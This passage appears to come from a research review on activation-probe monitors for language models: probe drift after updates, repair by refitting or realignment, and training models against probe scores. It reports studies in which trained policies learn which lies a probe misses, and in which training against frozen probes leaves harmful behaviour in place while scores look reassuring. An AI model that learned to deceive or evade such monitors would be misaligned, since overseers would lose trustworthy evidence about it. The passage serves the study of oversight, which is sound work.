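| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

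Quantisation is meant to preserve what the network computes and fine-tuning is meant to change it, so the direction of the result is not surprising. The size of the gap is more informative, but the 1,680 fine-tuning cells are weaker evidence than 1,680 independent tests would be, because they all come from eight trained adapters, four per model. The merged and unmerged versions of an adapter compute practically the same thing, and they failed in almost exactly the same cells.

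Across all updates, probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of cells, compared with 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. Detecting personal information may depend on fine details of the text that fine-tuning easily displaces. Some of the adapters were also trained to remove personal information, which probably changed the activations those probes use.

A small fall in AUC can hide a larger practical loss. For the high-stakes probes, the median AUC fell by only 0.014, but the share of positive cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points. A monitor for rare events has to work at low false-alarm rates, so the drop in cases caught matters more.

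Tsatsos's probes lost little or no accuracy after distillation and instruction tuning, which are also forms of fine-tuning. His results may differ from Duan's because the monitored property matters more than the type of fine-tuning. Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, the same prompts Duan used for the refusal probes, which were the most stable of Duan's four. Probes for personal information might have lost much more accuracy after the same distillation.

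Non-linear probes can also keep working as a model trains. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) use probes to predict whether a partly trained model will solve a given problem. The probes remained useful at later checkpoints, even though the model's ability, and therefore the correct prediction, had changed. At a single checkpoint, their best design had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.58 for a linear probe.

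### A moved signal or a lost one

A frozen probe can fail because the information has moved to a different direction in the activations or because the activations no longer contain it. Refitting the probe on the new model's activations helps distinguish these two cases.

Suppose the activations for the two classes form equally spread, round clouds, and an update rotates the line between their centres by an angle $\theta$. A frozen probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation. Its new AUC is

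$$\text{AUC}_{\text{frozen}}=\Phi\big(\cos\theta\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_{\text{base}})\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. For a base AUC of 0.95:

| Change in the model | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 35° | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Clouds half as far apart, no rotation | 0.79 | 0.79 |

A frozen probe gives the same result for the last two changes, and only refitting distinguishes them. The formula also shows why moderate rotations do little harm. The probes that Tsatsos moved to distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the formula predicts from the angles. Some of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probes' weights.

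In 42 of Duan's cells, refitting recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so almost all of the signal had moved rather than disappeared. Refitting recovered only about half of the lost accuracy in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), which studied a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The probes in that study identify which task a prompt has assigned to a given name. During training, the accuracy of a frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792.

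The other half isn't necessarily lost information, because a refitted linear probe may have too little data, or the information may have taken a form that no linear probe can use. A low score after refitting therefore doesn't show that the information is gone, although a high score does show that it is available. Ravulapalli and Chadha say that their comparison doesn't separate rotation from information loss. In another of their tests on the same model, refitted probes showed no clear decline.

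The amount of drift under reinforcement learning also varies. Tsatsos excluded several checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning from his study because their activations had barely changed from the base model's.

### Repair without new labels

Refitting requires labelled examples, but a moved signal can be recovered without them. Duan ran the old and the updated model on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a map $A$ that turns the new activations into approximations of the old ones. If $\phi'(x)$ is the updated model's activation on prompt $x$ and $h$ is the frozen probe, the repaired monitor computes

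$$h\big(A\,\phi'(x)\big).$$

Of 216 cells in this experiment, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted as successful under a lenient standard, which required only recovering half the lost AUC or reaching an AUC above 0.70. Average results were much better than this standard required. Probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so the repair depended on the correspondence between the two models' activations.

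Realignment assumes that the old model's activation is still the right target for the same input. This is reasonable for Duan's four monitors, because updating the model doesn't change whether a prompt contains a phone number. The assumption is doubtful for properties of the model's own behaviour. If the old model answered a question honestly and the new one answers it deceptively, mapping the new activation onto the old one could remove the evidence of deception. For such properties, developers need new labels for the new model's behaviour.

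Checking every probe after every update may be impractical. Duan therefore trained a predictor of large drops in probe performance, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model. When 30% of the cells could be rechecked, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simple averages from earlier updates did. Developers can use these predictions to decide what to recheck first, but they still need a new measurement to know whether a probe works.

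### Using the score in training

Training a model on a monitor's score exposes the monitor to the same risk of overoptimisation as a reward model.

The mildest use of a monitor is in labelling. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied a method in which a probe checks pairs of truthful and deceptive replies. If the probe flags a reply, an expensive judge who recognises lies evaluates it. Otherwise, it goes to a cheaper judge, who prefers a convincing lie to the truth. In their simulation, the judges choose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time and a detected one 12% of the time. These choices are used to train a reward model, which is then used to train a policy.

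The probe labels a fixed dataset before the policy trains, so its outputs can't change the inputs it labels. The policy can still learn from those labels which lies the probe misses. With a probe that catches 60% of lies, the labels favor the truthful reply in 64% of comparisons, but a reward model that can tell detected lies from undetected ones learns to score the undetected ones above the truth. With a probe that catches 99%, few undetected lies remain in the dataset, and undetected deception in the final policy fell from 34% of replies for a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% for one with 405 billion.

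The researchers also refitted the probe on the trained policies' activations, and the measured deception rates hardly changed, so an outdated probe doesn't explain the result. But the policies stayed close to their starting points, and stronger training might expose more of the probe's blind spots.

A more direct method trains the model to lower the probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, compares frozen probes with continuously refitted ones. Each step of training runs as follows:

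1. The model writes replies to a set of prompts.
2. Probes score the activations behind those replies for harmfulness or dishonesty.
3. An update to the model lowers the scores, and a KL penalty limits changes on ordinary requests.
4. In the refitted version, the researchers run the updated model on a fixed set of labelled texts and adjust the probes to its new activations.

In the harmfulness experiments, training against frozen probes met its objective but left much of the harmful behaviour in place. With refitted probes, harmfulness fell substantially in two models that had previously complied with harmful requests. In a separate honesty experiment, Qwen3-14B's score on a test of whether it contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, and to 0.75 with a set of them.

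General ability, measured on knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, changed little. For the main comparisons, the researchers chose the best checkpoint that kept at least 95% of the original average. Behaviour on harmful requests was worse than the scores suggest. The models almost never refused openly. They often reinterpreted the request or wrote something useless, and many replies were broken text. A probe's score penalises an unwanted property without specifying a good answer. The honesty experiment didn't have this problem, and its replies stayed coherent.

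Linear probes could also still detect the monitored properties after training against refitted probes. Probes fitted from scratch had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for honesty, compared with 0.99. These AUCs are for held-out texts from the same source as the probes' training data. They show that the trained model still represents the difference between such texts, but not that a probe would catch the model's own remaining lies.

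Refitting here is only partly like DAgger. It records new activations at every step but reuses the same labelled texts. The probes can therefore adjust when the model changes how it represents known examples, but a new form of deception in its replies would get no label. Covering that case would require judging samples of the current model's replies and adding them to the labelled texts.

### Should monitors stay out of training?

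Some researchers think developers should never train on the signals they use to inspect a model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* attributes this view to a 2025 essay by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, "The Most Forbidden Technique". They worry that a model trained this way may learn to evade the monitor without behaving any better. Developers would then lose a source of evidence without noticing, because the monitor's scores would still be reassuring.

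The results with refitted probes count against the claim that this always happens. But they come from models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with limited training, and the researchers leave open what stronger optimisation would do. The researchers agree with Neel Nanda, who helped develop the Gemini probes and argued in 2026 that both the benefits and the risks deserve experiments.

The researchers judged the models' replies separately, which showed them that the frozen probes had failed. A developer may not have such a check. It works for harmful instructions because they are visible in text. For concealed intentions, a probe may be the best evidence anyone has, and no separate test would reveal that training had made the probe unreliable, so the case for keeping a monitor out of training is strongest there.

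A developer could train against some probes and reserve others for auditing. As with reward ensembles, shared errors limit the benefit, so the reserved probes should be trained on different data. The developer also should not use the reserved probes' results to choose which training run to keep, because that would select for runs that the probes misjudge.
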